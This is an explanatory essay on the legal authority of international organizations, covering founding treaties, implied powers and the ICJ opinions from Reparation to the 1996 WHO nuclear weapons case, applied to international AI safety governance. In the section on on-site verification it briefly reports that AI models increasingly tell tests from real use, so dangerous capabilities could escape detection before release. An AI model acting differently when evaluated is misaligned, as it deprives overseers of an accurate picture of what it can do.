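# Legal mandates, implied powers and AI safety in international organizations

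## What does it mean for an international organization to have legal authority?

An international organization is a body that states set up, normally by treaty, to pursue shared aims. It has its own organs and staff and is a legal person separate from its members. It has no territory, no population and no general right to govern. Its legal authority consists of what its member states have agreed it may do, plus whatever a court or the members later accept as following from that agreement.

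By late 2026 several such organizations had taken up artificial intelligence. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy market economies, have each issued recommendations on it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has opened a convention on AI for signature. In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. It is much less clear which of these bodies, if any, has the legal authority to make a government or an AI company act against its will.

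### Founding treaties and attributed powers

A founding treaty, which lawyers call a constituent instrument, creates an organization and sets its purposes, organs and powers. The UN Charter is one, and so is the Constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), despite its name. A recent example is the agreement that China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and 25 other countries signed in July 2026 to establish a new intergovernmental organization for AI in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organization's aims are to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Aims of this kind state a purpose. To find out whether the organization could demand anything of it, a government would have to look at the clauses that grant powers.

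According to *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers* (Sarooshi, 2003), a state confers the powers in an organization's founding treaty only once it has ratified the treaty, which means formally confirming its consent. Signing the treaty is not usually enough. Sarooshi adds that a state that confers a power has not necessarily agreed to be bound by every use of it, and in some arrangements the state may take the power back.

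This rests on the principle of attributed powers, under which an organization has only the powers its member states gave it. An international organization therefore needs a treaty that lets it make rules on a new technology, while a parliament does not. The leading modern statement of the principle is the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion, which is a non-binding but influential answer to a legal question from an authorized body. The Court, the UN's principal judicial organ, wrote that organizations do not, "unlike States, possess a general competence". Under what it called the principle of speciality, states give organizations their powers, and the common interests those states entrusted to them set the limits. *Powers of IOs*, a set of university lectures by Annoni, cites the same rule from the EU's own treaties,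 under which any competence the member states have not conferred on the Union remains with them.

The principle also gives organizations some latitude. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, considered the European Commission of the Danube, which dealt with navigation on that river. The judges said the commission had only the functions its statute gave it, but could exercise them "to their full extent" wherever the statute imposed no restriction.

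### Competence and power

An organization's mandate has two parts. Its subject-matter competence is the range of topics it may deal with. Its powers are the kinds of acts it may perform, such as recommending, binding its members or inspecting.

The UN General Assembly shows that an organization can have competence over a subject without the power to make binding rules on it. Article 10 of the United Nations Charter lets the Assembly discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter, which is about as broad a field as any organization has. On those matters it "may make recommendations". If the Assembly voted 190 to 3 that companies must submit their most capable AI models to outside testing before release, the topic would fall within its competence. But no company or state would have a legal duty to comply, including the 190 states that voted in favor. The resolution might carry political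 weight, and some governments might pass laws because of it, but any legal duty would then come from those laws.

An organization may be competent to deal with the effects of an activity but not with its legality. Before the 1996 opinion, the WHO had asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court held that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take preventive measures to protect populations. But the legality of using the weapons was outside its competence, because the effects on health would be the same whether the use was legal or not. On similar reasoning, a health agency might be competent to prepare hospitals for an epidemic engineered with the help of an AI model, but not to decide whether a company may train such a model.

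### The ladder of legal acts

The acts open to an organization form a rough ladder, ordered by how far each one intrudes on a state's freedom.

| Act | What the organization does | Effect on a state that disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Gathers evidence and publishes findings | None |
| Recommendation | Urges states to act in a certain way | No duty to comply, though some founding treaties make states report on what they did |
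| Sponsored treaty | Prepares a text and opens it for states to join | None, unless the state joins |
| Binding decision | Decides a matter for its members | A duty to comply, if the state has accepted that power |
| Inspection | Sends people to check facts on site | A duty to admit them, if the state has agreed to one |
| Sanction | Attaches a cost to a breach, such as the loss of voting rights | The state bears the cost |

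An organization can have some of these powers without the others. A treaty could let its inspectors visit and report without giving it the right to issue orders. Many organizations can bind their members on internal matters, such as the budget, but on little else.

The WHO Constitution lists the milder acts in a single article, quoted by the International Court of Justice, under which the organization may "study and report", "make recommendations" and "propose conventions, agreements and regulations". The UN's new scientific panel on AI has much less authority. The UN General Assembly's *A/RES/79/325* (2025), which set the panel's terms, calls for one annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". A US representative still objected to the panel, saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, according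 to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. In law, a panel that may only publish assessments takes no authority from anyone. The objection makes more sense as a worry about later rules, which such studies often shape.

An international organization that sponsors a treaty needs only the power to prepare and propose the text, which its founding treaty often grants explicitly. The sponsored treaty may contain binding obligations, but each state takes these on by joining, so the organization does not need the power to impose them.

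The Council of Europe's AI convention shows that sponsoring a treaty is not an exercise of implied power over the states that join. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories (20 states and the European Union) and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, according to the website of Alain Berset, the Council's Secretary General. So two years after it opened for signature, it bound nobody. The signatories include Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, none of which belongs to the Council. The Council has no power, written or unwritten, to legislate for these countries, so the convention can bind them only if they ratify it. A successful convention is therefore poor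 evidence that its sponsor could have imposed the same rules by itself.

### Fresh consent and reinterpretation

When an organization lacks a power it needs, states can grant that power by consenting to a new treaty, protocol or amendment. The alternative is to reinterpret the existing text.

Member states give fresh consent, by amending an organization's founding treaty, more often than is commonly assumed. WHO members amended their constitution five times between 1960 and 1994. Amendments don't always need every member's agreement. An amendment to the UN Charter takes effect for all members once two thirds of them have ratified it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. A state that is outvoted has still consented in the sense that it accepted this procedure when it joined.

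States can also give an organization a power through a separate agreement, without amending its founding treaty. Sarooshi gives the example of the peace treaty with Italy after the Second World War. It left the future of Italy's African colonies to Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union, and provided that the UN General Assembly would decide if the four could not agree within a year. They could not, so from 1949 the Assembly settled the future of Libya, Eritrea and Somalia. The Assembly can ordinarily only make recommendations on such matters, but here it could decide because the states concerned had agreed to that by treaty.

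According to Sarooshi, any arrangement of this type raises two questions. The first is whether the states are conferring a new power by treaty or only asking the organization to use one it already has. The second is whether the organization is competent to exercise the power they offer. A group of governments could in principle sign a short treaty giving an existing body the right to inspect AI laboratories on their territory, but they would still have to check that the body's founding treaty allowed it to accept the job.

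Reinterpretation is quicker, and its limits are less clear. The International Court of Justice has called founding treaties "treaties of a particular type", and whoever interprets one may consider the organization's objectives, what it needs to work effectively, and its own practice. Courts also accept that an organization may have unwritten powers that are essential to its duties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters take later practice into account where it "establishes the agreement of the parties" about what the text means.

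The nuclear weapons case tested that last route. The WHO had requested an opinion through a single resolution, which passed "not without opposition". The Court found that this resolution could not show that the members had agreed to read their constitution as covering the legality of weapons. It also found that a valid majority vote could not give the organization a power it lacked. Reinterpretation therefore also depends on consent, but that consent has to be inferred, and others may infer a government's consent from its silence.

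### Mandate creep

Mandate creep is the gradual spread of an organization's work into fields or functions that its members did not clearly assign to it. The term is usually used as a criticism, but this definition is neutral, because the same growth can equally be seen as adaptation and some of it is lawful.

Sarooshi describes the complaint that organizations have increasingly interpreted their own powers, even powers to make binding decisions, in a way that "blurs the role of State consent". Annoni sets out the case for flexibility, which is that an organization limited to what its text says becomes a puppet of its members, and that no founder can think of every contingency. Governments also disagree. *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ*, a study of the WHO case, records that some states saw organizations such as the WHO as existing solely for the tasks spelled out in their founding treaties,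 with only the implied powers absolutely necessary to achieve them.

Founding treaties drafted in the 1940s could not have assigned AI safety to an organization by name, so the question of legal authority arises in much of the older organizations' work on AI. It matters a good deal whether an organization is applying its existing powers to a new topic or claiming new powers. In the first case, a state that dislikes the result can usually ignore it, as it could ignore a recommendation on any other topic. But if an organization that had only given advice began to demand information or access, it would be taking something from its members that they could not get back by ignoring it.

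### Catastrophic AI risk and five functions

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The UN's scientific panel warned in June 2026 of "catastrophic harm" from AI, whether the systems act by themselves or people misuse them, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), a page from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on the labor market. Catastrophic risk, as defined here, covers the worst cases of malicious use and malfunction but excludes effects on the labor market.

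Private companies build most of the leading AI systems and hold much of the evidence about them, so a body that wants to reduce this risk needs access to their laboratories. It must also decide quickly, because the systems change within months.

An organization of states seldom has direct authority over a company. Normally a state accepts a duty and then imposes it on companies through its own law. For example, when the EU ratified the Council of Europe's convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to private companies through its AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. An organization can therefore fail to reach a laboratory either because the state does not accept the duty or because the state does not impose it on the company.

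The most important functions for a body with this task are setting standards, obtaining information, verifying on site, ordering a halt, and updating its rules quickly.

Without common standards, each company decides for itself how much danger is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Most such risk management remains voluntary. An international organization can set a standard through a recommendation alone, but to make it compulsory, the organization needs a treaty that states have joined or the power to make binding decisions.

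Getting information is the next difficulty, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company meets a standard without knowing what its models can do or what went wrong in its tests. Any organization may ask for this information, but it has a right to receive it only if states have accepted a duty to collect it from companies and pass it on.

Even a full answer may be wrong, so on-site verification counts as a separate function. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Inspectors who can examine the model and training records and question the people who ran the tests are more likely to catch this than readers of a published score. States are also very unlikely to have granted an organization the power to enter private premises by implication.

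A power to order a halt matters because some harms are irreversible, and penalties afterwards do not help. Voluntary restraint is a weak substitute because a company that stops alone may lose ground to rivals and cannot easily check whether they have stopped too. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres warned in September 2026 that pauses which are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not address the problem. An effective halt needs a binding decision, verification, and probably some sanction for a state that declines to enforce it.

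Rules on AI also become outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A body that can revise its rules within weeks can risk acting early, because its mistakes do less harm. Ordinary treaty-making is too slow for this, as the Council of Europe's two-year wait for ratifications illustrates. States would have to agree in advance to give some organ of the body the considerable power to change technical rules without each state's ratification.

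## When may an organization use powers its founding treaty does not state?

An international organization may use a power its founding treaty does not mention if it needs that power for the work its members gave it. Lawyers call this an implied power. International judges have reasoned this way since the 1920s, but they have disagreed about how strong the need must be and what the organization must need the power for.

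The doctrine of implied powers comes from US constitutional law. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the US Supreme Court upheld a national bank, although the Constitution does not mention one. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that Congress could choose any means "plainly adapted" to a legitimate end, so long as the Constitution did not prohibit it. Gadkowski (2016) points out in *The doctrine of implied powers of international organizations* that the doctrine could not enter international law unchanged, because an organization of states is not a federal state.

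### The opinions of the 1920s

The first international case concerned a convention against night work in bakeries. The International Labour Organization (ILO), which drafts labor treaties for states to ratify, had adopted the convention, which also covered owners who did their own baking. Employers objected that the organization existed to protect workers. In 1926 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that the ILO could regulate an employer's own work "incidentally", in the course of protecting employees. The court reasoned that the founding states had clearly meant to give the ILO a very broad role in improving labor conditions, and that it was "not conceivable" that they wanted to stop it from proposing measures essential to that end.

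Some scholars whom Gadkowski cites doubt that the judges found an implied power here, rather than reading the treaty generously. Either way, governments risked little, because the ILO was asking only to draft and propose rules, and a state that disliked the one on bakers could decline to ratify it.

The Danube opinion of 1927 fits the same pattern, since it allowed the river commission to use its existing functions fully. In 1928 the judges went slightly further in a case about a joint commission that carried out agreements between Greece and Turkey. They held that any interpretation "capable of impeding the work of the Commission" in its field went against the spirit of the clauses that created the commission. Gadkowski suggests this could count as the first judicial recognition of implied powers, although the commission was a joint organ of two states and not an international organization.

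### Reparation for Injuries (1949)

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. That December the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on whether the UN could bring an international claim against a state responsible for an injury to a UN agent on duty. The Assembly asked separately about damage to the UN itself and damage to the victim or the victim's heirs. It also asked how a claim for the victim would fit with the rights of the victim's own country, which makes such claims under the traditional rule.

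The UN Charter did not say whether the UN was a legal person in international law, and the International Court of Justice began with that question in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). The judges noted that the UN had its own organs and tasks, that its members had promised it "every assistance", and that it had already concluded treaties in its own name. They concluded that these arrangements could be explained only if the UN held international rights and duties of its own. That made it an international person, though not a state and still less a "super-State".

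The judges held that an organization's rights depend on its aims and tasks, which its founding documents may state or only imply, and which practice may develop further. The UN therefore did not necessarily have every right a state has. But the Court reasoned that the UN could not do its work if every claim required joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries, so its members must have given it the capacity to bring claims when its work required them. The Court agreed unanimously that the UN could bring claims for damage to itself.

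Whether the UN could claim for the victim's damage was a harder question, because the Charter gave it no express power to do so. The judges held that, besides its written powers, the UN has those that its members gave it "by necessary implication, as being essential to the performance of its duties", a test that later cases repeat.

The judges then applied the test to the work of UN agents. The UN sends people on dangerous missions. An agent's home state may have no legal ground for a claim, or no wish to make one, and a stateless agent has no home state. Agents who must rely on their own governments for protection may also lose some of the independence that the Charter requires of UN staff. The judges concluded, by eleven votes to four, that the UN's capacity to protect its agents "arises by necessary intendment out of the Charter". "Intendment" is an old legal word for the meaning the law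 attributes to a text.

Israel was not yet a UN member, so the Court also had to decide whether the UN could claim against a state that had never accepted the Charter. It held that the UN could, because fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, had been able to create a legal person that even non-members had to recognize. Where both the UN and the victim's country could bring a claim, the Court found that no rule gave either priority and left them to reach an agreement.

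The Court implied a modest power. It let the UN complain that a state had broken an existing duty, but created no new duties for members. The UN still could not bring a state before a tribunal without that state's consent. In December 1949, the UN General Assembly's *Resolution of the General Assembly on Reparation for Injuries* (1949) called it "highly desirable" to secure reparation, and Israel paid compensation the following year.

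### Hackworth's narrower test

Judge Green Hackworth of the United States agreed that the UN could claim for its own losses, but not for the victim's. Hackworth (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, presumed that states had written down the powers they wanted the UN to have. "Implied powers flow from a grant of expressed powers", he wrote, and extend only to what is necessary to exercise those express powers.

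He could point to written provisions to support the UN's right to claim for its own losses. The Charter gives the UN the legal capacity it needs for its functions, and a 1946 convention lets it make contracts, own property and go to court. An organization that can do all this must be able to assert claims. He found no comparable provision that implied a right to claim on the victim's behalf.

He also denied that the UN needed this power. Victims were still nationals of their own countries, and claims could still be made in the usual way. He thought the majority's argument about independence placed "a rather low estimate" on the loyalty of UN staff. He also objected that the founding treaties of the International Monetary Fund, the WHO, UNESCO and several other bodies have nearly the same clause on staff independence, so on the majority's reasoning each could bring diplomatic claims too. If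 the UN wanted this power, its members could grant it by agreement, and then "no one could question its authority".

The two sides disagreed less in practice than their language suggests. Hackworth would have let the UN recover, as part of its own loss, whatever compensation it had paid to a victim's family under a contract or an established policy. His reasoning was also less strictly textual than his test. He based the UN's right to claim for its own losses partly on an "inherent right of self-preservation", which the Charter does not grant in those words.

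In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha*, Badawi (1949) wrote that although international organizations resemble one another, the competence of each depends on "the terms of its constitution". A power that judges find in the UN Charter is therefore not automatically available to UNESCO or the WHO.

### Effect of Awards (1954)

The next case tested whether an organization could use an unwritten power to bind itself. In 1953 the UN Administrative Tribunal, a court the General Assembly had created for staff disputes, awarded compensation to several employees whose contracts the UN had ended without their agreement. The Secretary-General asked the Assembly for money to pay them. Some members resisted, and the Assembly asked the Court whether the Assembly had the right "on any grounds" to refuse.

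Nishitani's *The Doctrine of Implied Powers* sets out the United States' argument against the awards. The US government accepted that an organ with an objective under the Charter also has the powers essential to that objective, provided they are consistent with the rest of the Charter. But it argued that the UN could recruit and manage a competent staff without a tribunal whose judgments were final. It also argued that the Charter makes the Secretary-General responsible for staff, and that the Assembly could not use an implied power to give part of that authority to someone else.

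The Court rejected both arguments. The judges thought that giving UN employees no judicial remedy would "hardly be consistent" with the Charter's aim of promoting justice for individuals. They considered a tribunal essential to an efficient secretariat, and the power to create one again arose by necessary intendment. The Assembly could also limit the Secretary-General's authority over staff, because the Charter expressly allows the Assembly to make staff regulations.

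Hackworth dissented again, arguing that the Charter already lets the Assembly set up subsidiary organs and that the doctrine of implied powers exists to implement written powers, not "to supplant or vary" them. He considered the tribunal a subsidiary organ like any other. The majority replied that a subsidiary organ carries out the Assembly's own functions, and that the Assembly has no judicial functions to delegate. It concluded that the Assembly had created "an independent and truly judicial body" and had to honor that body's awards.

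The Court also held that the Assembly alone could choose what kind of tribunal to set up, even though one whose judgments were not final would have been a smaller step. So once an organization shows that it needs a power of some kind, it does not have to show that it chose the mildest version, which makes the word "essential" less demanding than it looks. But the case concerned relations between an employer and its staff, an area in which states have usually allowed organizations considerable freedom.

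### Certain Expenses (1962)

Peacekeeping caused a larger dispute over money and over which organ could act. In 1956 Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. Vetoes blocked the Security Council, so the General Assembly set up the United Nations Emergency Force to supervise the end of the fighting. In 1960 the Security Council authorized a second force for the newly independent Congo. The Congo operation was expensive, and the Assembly appropriated $100 million to fund it for ten months of 1961. Some members refused to pay their share of the cost of one or both forces.

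Article 17 of the Charter requires members to bear "the expenses of the Organization" in the shares the Assembly sets. In December 1961 the Assembly asked the Court whether those expenses included the peacekeeping costs. Opposing states argued that the Charter reserves action on peace and security to the Security Council. They said the Assembly can only make recommendations, so it could not oblige anyone to pay for carrying them out.

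In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice noted that the Charter gives the Security Council "primary", not exclusive, responsibility for peace. Only the Council can order coercive action against a state, but the General Assembly can recommend measures and organize peacekeeping at the request, or with the consent, of the states concerned. The 1956 UN force had entered Egypt with the government's consent and had no mandate to enter by force. Because the Court upheld the operation on the basis of that consent, the case is an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes to derive a right of inspection from an organization's general purposes.

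The judges then said that the UN's purposes are broad but not unlimited, and that members keep their freedom of action in matters they have not entrusted to it. But when the UN takes action that it can plausibly defend as appropriate for one of its stated purposes, "the presumption is that such action is not ultra vires", that is, not beyond its legal powers. If the wrong organ took the action, that was an internal irregularity, and the UN might still have to pay for it.

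Part of the reason was that the UN has no procedure for striking down an invalid act, as national legal systems often do. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, which drew up the Charter, the delegates did not accept proposals to give the International Court of Justice the final word on the Charter's meaning. As a result, the Court said, "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction". The Court held by nine votes to five that the costs were expenses of the UN.

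*Certain Expenses* is weaker authority for unwritten powers than its presumption suggests. The judges found a written basis for most of what the Assembly had done, and Article 17 expressly states the duty to pay. A state can also, in principle, rebut the presumption. But after 1962 a state that objected to an act within the UN's purposes had to explain why the act was unlawful, whereas in 1949 the UN had to show that a power was essential.

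In the Assembly's budget committee, one delegate hoped that members would use the opinion to settle the problem of unpaid obligations for good, according to a United Nations summary record. The Assembly accepted the opinion in December 1962, but the Soviet Union and France, among others, still refused to pay. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member loses its vote in the Assembly once its arrears reach two years' contributions. The Soviet Union had passed that mark by late 1964, and the United States demanded that the Assembly apply the rule. To avoid a confrontation, delegates got through almost the whole 1964–65 session without formal votes. In August 1965 the United States gave up its demand but reserved the same freedom to refuse payment. The UN had won the legal argument, but its members would not enforce Article 19 against a great power.

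### Three theories

The opinions and dissents contain elements of three theories about where unwritten powers come from.

| Theory | An unwritten power exists if | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Implied from express powers | It is necessary for using a power that the treaty expressly grants | The organization must name the express power and show the necessity |
| Implied from purposes | It is essential to the purposes or functions that the treaty sets | The organization must show that it cannot do its job properly otherwise |
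| Inherent powers | Using it serves the organization's aims and the treaty does not forbid it | The objecting state must find the prohibition |

Hackworth held the narrowest theory, and the majority in *Reparation* reasoned from the organization's purposes and functions. The Norwegian lawyer Finn Seyersted developed the theory of inherent powers, under which an organization, like a state, does not need to trace each act to a grant in its treaty. In Seyersted's version, an organization still cannot impose duties on its members unless they have agreed to them. No opinion of the Court clearly adopts this theory, although the presumption in *Certain Expenses* comes close to it.

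The theories differ most over ordinary administrative projects. Suppose states set up an organization to prevent the failure of large dams, and its treaty empowers it only to recommend safety standards. After several collapses, the staff want to create an incident register where engineers anywhere could look up what went wrong at other dams. Governments would report voluntarily.

Under the first theory, the staff must connect the register to the power to recommend. They could argue that nobody can write sensible standards without knowing how dams fail. This argument is respectable, but it would be weaker if governments already published good accident reports, because the organization could then write its standards without a register. A reader as strict as Hackworth might tell the organization to ask its members to amend the treaty.

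If powers follow from purposes, the staff don't have to link the register to standards. They need to show that it is essential to preventing dam failures, perhaps because the same design faults recur in different countries and no single government sees enough cases to notice. Most lawyers would probably accept this argument. Under the theory of inherent powers, the staff may start the register if the budget allows, because it serves the organization's aim and nothing in the treaty forbids it.

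Now suppose that few governments send reports, and the organization declares that every member must report each serious incident within 30 days. The first theory does not justify this rule, because an organization can make recommendations without compelling anyone to supply information. Seyersted's theory does not justify it either, because the members never agreed to such a duty. Only the theory based on purposes might. Compulsory reporting is arguably "essential", because a register with large gaps may miss the faults it exists to catch. But the classic opinions give this argument little support. In 1949 the states already owed the duties that the UN wanted to enforce, in 1954 the new obligation fell on the UN itself, and in 1962 the Charter already required members to pay.

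A treaty's drafters can settle the choice in advance. Gadkowski, in *The Basis for the Implication of Powers of International Organizations*, gives the example of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the deep ocean floor. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea gives it only the powers expressly conferred and incidental powers "implicit in, and necessary for" exercising them in its area of work. This wording is close to Hackworth's test, and Gadkowski takes it as a sign that Hackworth's doubts have persisted.

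### How practice hardens into law

In the dam example, a court might never hear the case. The organization's own lawyers would read the treaty, the governing council would approve the register, and the work would start. Arsanjani's *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes*, a report for an association of international lawyers, describes this as normal. Organizations interpret their founding treaties almost daily, and amending a treaty is slow and difficult. Outside review is rare and usually takes the form of an advisory opinion, which the organization itself must request.

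An interpretation of a founding treaty gains legal force through repeated use. An organ acts on it, and the members do not object. The next time the question arises, legal advisers cite the earlier case, and states that want to object have to explain why they did not do so before. Eventually a court may treat the accumulated practice as evidence of what the treaty means. According to Arsanjani, an interpretation that the members generally accept is authoritative even if some of them disagree, and it sometimes informally amends the treaty.

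Voting in the Security Council is the best-known example. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for decisions on matters of substance. Read literally, the article blocks a decision if a permanent member abstains. But since the UN's early years, the Council has adopted decisions despite such abstentions, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice upheld this practice because UN members had generally accepted it.

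The International Court of Justice similarly relied on practice in *Certain Expenses*. To show that "budget" in Article 17 covers more than administration, it pointed out that the Assembly had voted every year since 1947 to provide for unforeseen costs of maintaining peace and security. No state voted against these provisions before 1960, except from 1952 to 1954, when there was a dispute over war decorations for Korea. Practice also helped the Court answer the complaint that the Secretary-General, rather than the Security Council, had chosen which states sent troops to the Congo. He had reported his choices to the Council, which unanimously commended him and then confirmed his authority.

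It is less clear what practice proves when a minority objects throughout. Gadkowski distinguishes implied powers, which go back to the founding treaty, from customary powers, which members create later by agreeing to them in practice. The 1956 peacekeeping force could not rest on a customary power, because France and the Soviet Union expressly denied that the Assembly had the necessary authority. Sir Percy Spender, one of the judges in 1962, raised a related objection in a separate opinion. A majority's repeated votes for its own reading of a treaty show what the majority thinks, but it is hard to see why they should bind states that voted against it. The objection seems right where a reading imposes new burdens, though it has less force where the dissenters can stay out of the activity.

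Organizations restrain themselves to some extent. Arsanjani finds that they have been cautious with clauses that specifically limit their competence, and have used their freedom mainly where the text is general. They also depend on their members' cooperation, which they could lose through a reckless interpretation. Timing therefore matters for a government worried about a new field of work, because an objection at the first meeting can stop a practice from becoming established, but one made after ten years of silence may come too late.

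### The problem of the stopping point

Critics of reasoning from purposes argue that it sets no natural limit on an organization's powers, because most organizations have broad purposes and almost any power would help with some of them. Clark (2021), in *The Teleological Turn in the Law of International Organisations*, traces the problem to a deliberate change after the Second World War. Courts had mostly viewed an organization as a contract among sovereign states, but in the early cases on the UN and the European Community they began to reason from the organization's goals and to treat it as an end in itself. Clark objects that states accept limits on their sovereignty for the sake of particular purposes, which they negotiate carefully and keep finite. When judges describe those purposes more and more abstractly, what the states agreed to becomes uncertain.

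Whether a power is essential depends on how the organization's purpose is described. If the dam organization's purpose is to prevent dam failures, an incident register may be essential, but flood insurance for people downstream is not. If its purpose is to protect people who live near rivers, the insurance begins to look essential too. The treaty may support either description, and the necessity test cannot settle which is right because it only covers what a given purpose requires. Gadkowski writes that treaties often define purposes so broadly that their meaning is unclear, and that real and effective implied powers need some list of express powers to build on.

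The wording of the test also loosened between the early opinions. In 1949 a power had to be "essential", but in 1962 an act only had to be "appropriate" for a purpose, at least to be presumed valid. Marshall had also used "appropriate" in 1819, but he was writing about a legislature that had a long list of written powers and whose laws courts could strike down.

Defenders of the broader approach can reply that the narrower test is not very certain either. "Necessary" can be stretched whether it means necessary for a purpose or for an express power, as Hackworth's appeal to self-preservation showed. They can also point out that judges used the broader reasoning over some four decades without giving any organization command over a state. The judges approved a draft rule on bakers, a claim for damages, a staff tribunal and a peacekeeping force that entered with its host's consent.

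That reply is convincing about the past, but it relies on the moderation of the judges and of the organizations that came to them. The same reasoning would have supported larger claims. In 1996 the Court refused such a claim from the WHO, partly by looking beyond the WHO's own purposes to how the UN system divides work among its agencies.

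## Where do implied powers stop?

The main authority on the limits of implied powers is the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion refusing to answer the WHO's question about nuclear weapons. The WHO asked only for legal advice, but the judges still found that the subject lay outside the WHO's competence.

### The 1996 opinion step by step

In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, where every WHO member has a vote, asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law "including the WHO Constitution", given their effects on health and the environment. WHO experts had studied those effects since the early 1980s. The Assembly considered it established that no health service could do much for the victims of even one such weapon, and that prevention was therefore the only remedy.

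Delegates disagreed about the request from the start. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, Judge Shigeru Oda noted that the WHO's Legal Counsel had repeatedly warned delegates that the organization was not competent to make the request. Thirty-five governments filed written statements, and the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke at the hearings.

The WHO is a specialized agency, an autonomous organization linked to the UN by agreement. Such an agency may ask the Court for an opinion only if the General Assembly has authorized it, the question is a legal one, and the question arises "within the scope of [its] activities". The WHO met the first two conditions. Some states objected that the question was political, but the judges replied that many legal questions have political aspects. The case therefore depended on whether the question arose within the scope of the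 WHO's activities.

The judges started from the text of Article 2 of the WHO Constitution, which lists 22 functions. None mentions the legality of a dangerous activity, and the judges found that none depends on it. A doctor treats radiation burns the same way whether or not the attack was lawful, and any studies or emergency plans the WHO prepared would also be the same.

The WHO's best answer was that if treatment is hopeless, it has to prevent the harm, and for that it needs to know whether the law already forbids nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice replied that the WHO may take only preventive measures that fall within its listed functions. The Court also quoted the WHO's experts, who had written in 1987 that it was not for them to outline the political steps that would remove the threat.

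This is the least convincing part of the opinion. One of the listed functions is to propose conventions on international health matters, and an organization considering whether to propose a ban would want to know if one already exists. The judges said only that this function, like the others the WHO had cited, lacked a "sufficient connection" with the question.

The judges then considered whether the WHO had an implied competence over the legality of nuclear weapons. They confirmed that organizations may have unwritten powers, because "the necessities of international life" can require them, and repeated the test from *Reparation*. But they held that this competence was not a necessary implication of the WHO's purposes, and that to find otherwise would be "tantamount to disregarding the principle of speciality". On this reading, an organization may use implied powers to carry out its own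 task but not to acquire another.

The judges also considered how the UN Charter divides work between the UN, which has powers of general scope, and the agencies linked to it, which each have powers in one sector. The WHO's responsibilities are therefore limited to health, and it may not take over work assigned to other bodies in the system. Questions about the use of force and disarmament belong to the UN. The judges added that the idea of a specialized agency would mean very little if an agency could address the legality of a weapon merely by showing that the weapon affected its objectives.

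Supporters of the request also argued that the World Health Assembly had adopted the resolution by the required majority. The Court held that a valid vote did not settle the matter, because the delegates got their powers from the founding treaty and could not enlarge them by voting. The UN General Assembly had also welcomed the WHO's request in its own resolution, but the judges read that as political support, not a ruling on the WHO's competence.

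The Court found, by eleven votes to three, that it could not give the opinion. On the same day it answered a similar question from the General Assembly, which may ask about "any legal question". *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ* suggests that the Assembly's request made the refusal easier, since the Court could be "legally exact and politically pragmatic at the same time".

The International Court of Justice still applies the three conditions. In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the ILO asked whether the convention protects the right to strike. The WHO's request had failed the condition that a question fall within the scope of the organization's activities. The Court took one paragraph to hold that the ILO's question "undoubtedly" fell within that scope, because the ILO exists to develop labor standards and regards this convention as fundamental.

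### Criticism and defense of the ruling

The international lawyer Dapo Akande argued in a 1998 article that the ruling departs from the Court's earlier case law. In *Reparation* the Court inferred an important power from the needs of the UN's work, and in *Certain Expenses* it presumed that an act appropriate to a UN purpose was lawful. In 1996 it gave the WHO no similar leeway, although a request for advice imposes no obligation on anyone.

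Judge Koroma, one of three dissenters, made a related complaint. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, he wrote that the Court had never before refused an advisory opinion for lack of jurisdiction. He thought the majority had misread the WHO's question, which asked whether the effects of nuclear weapons would breach states' health and environmental duties, not whether the weapons are lawful as such. If the wording was unclear, he argued, the Court should have reformulated it, as it had done in 1982 with a question it found "infelicitously expressed and vague".

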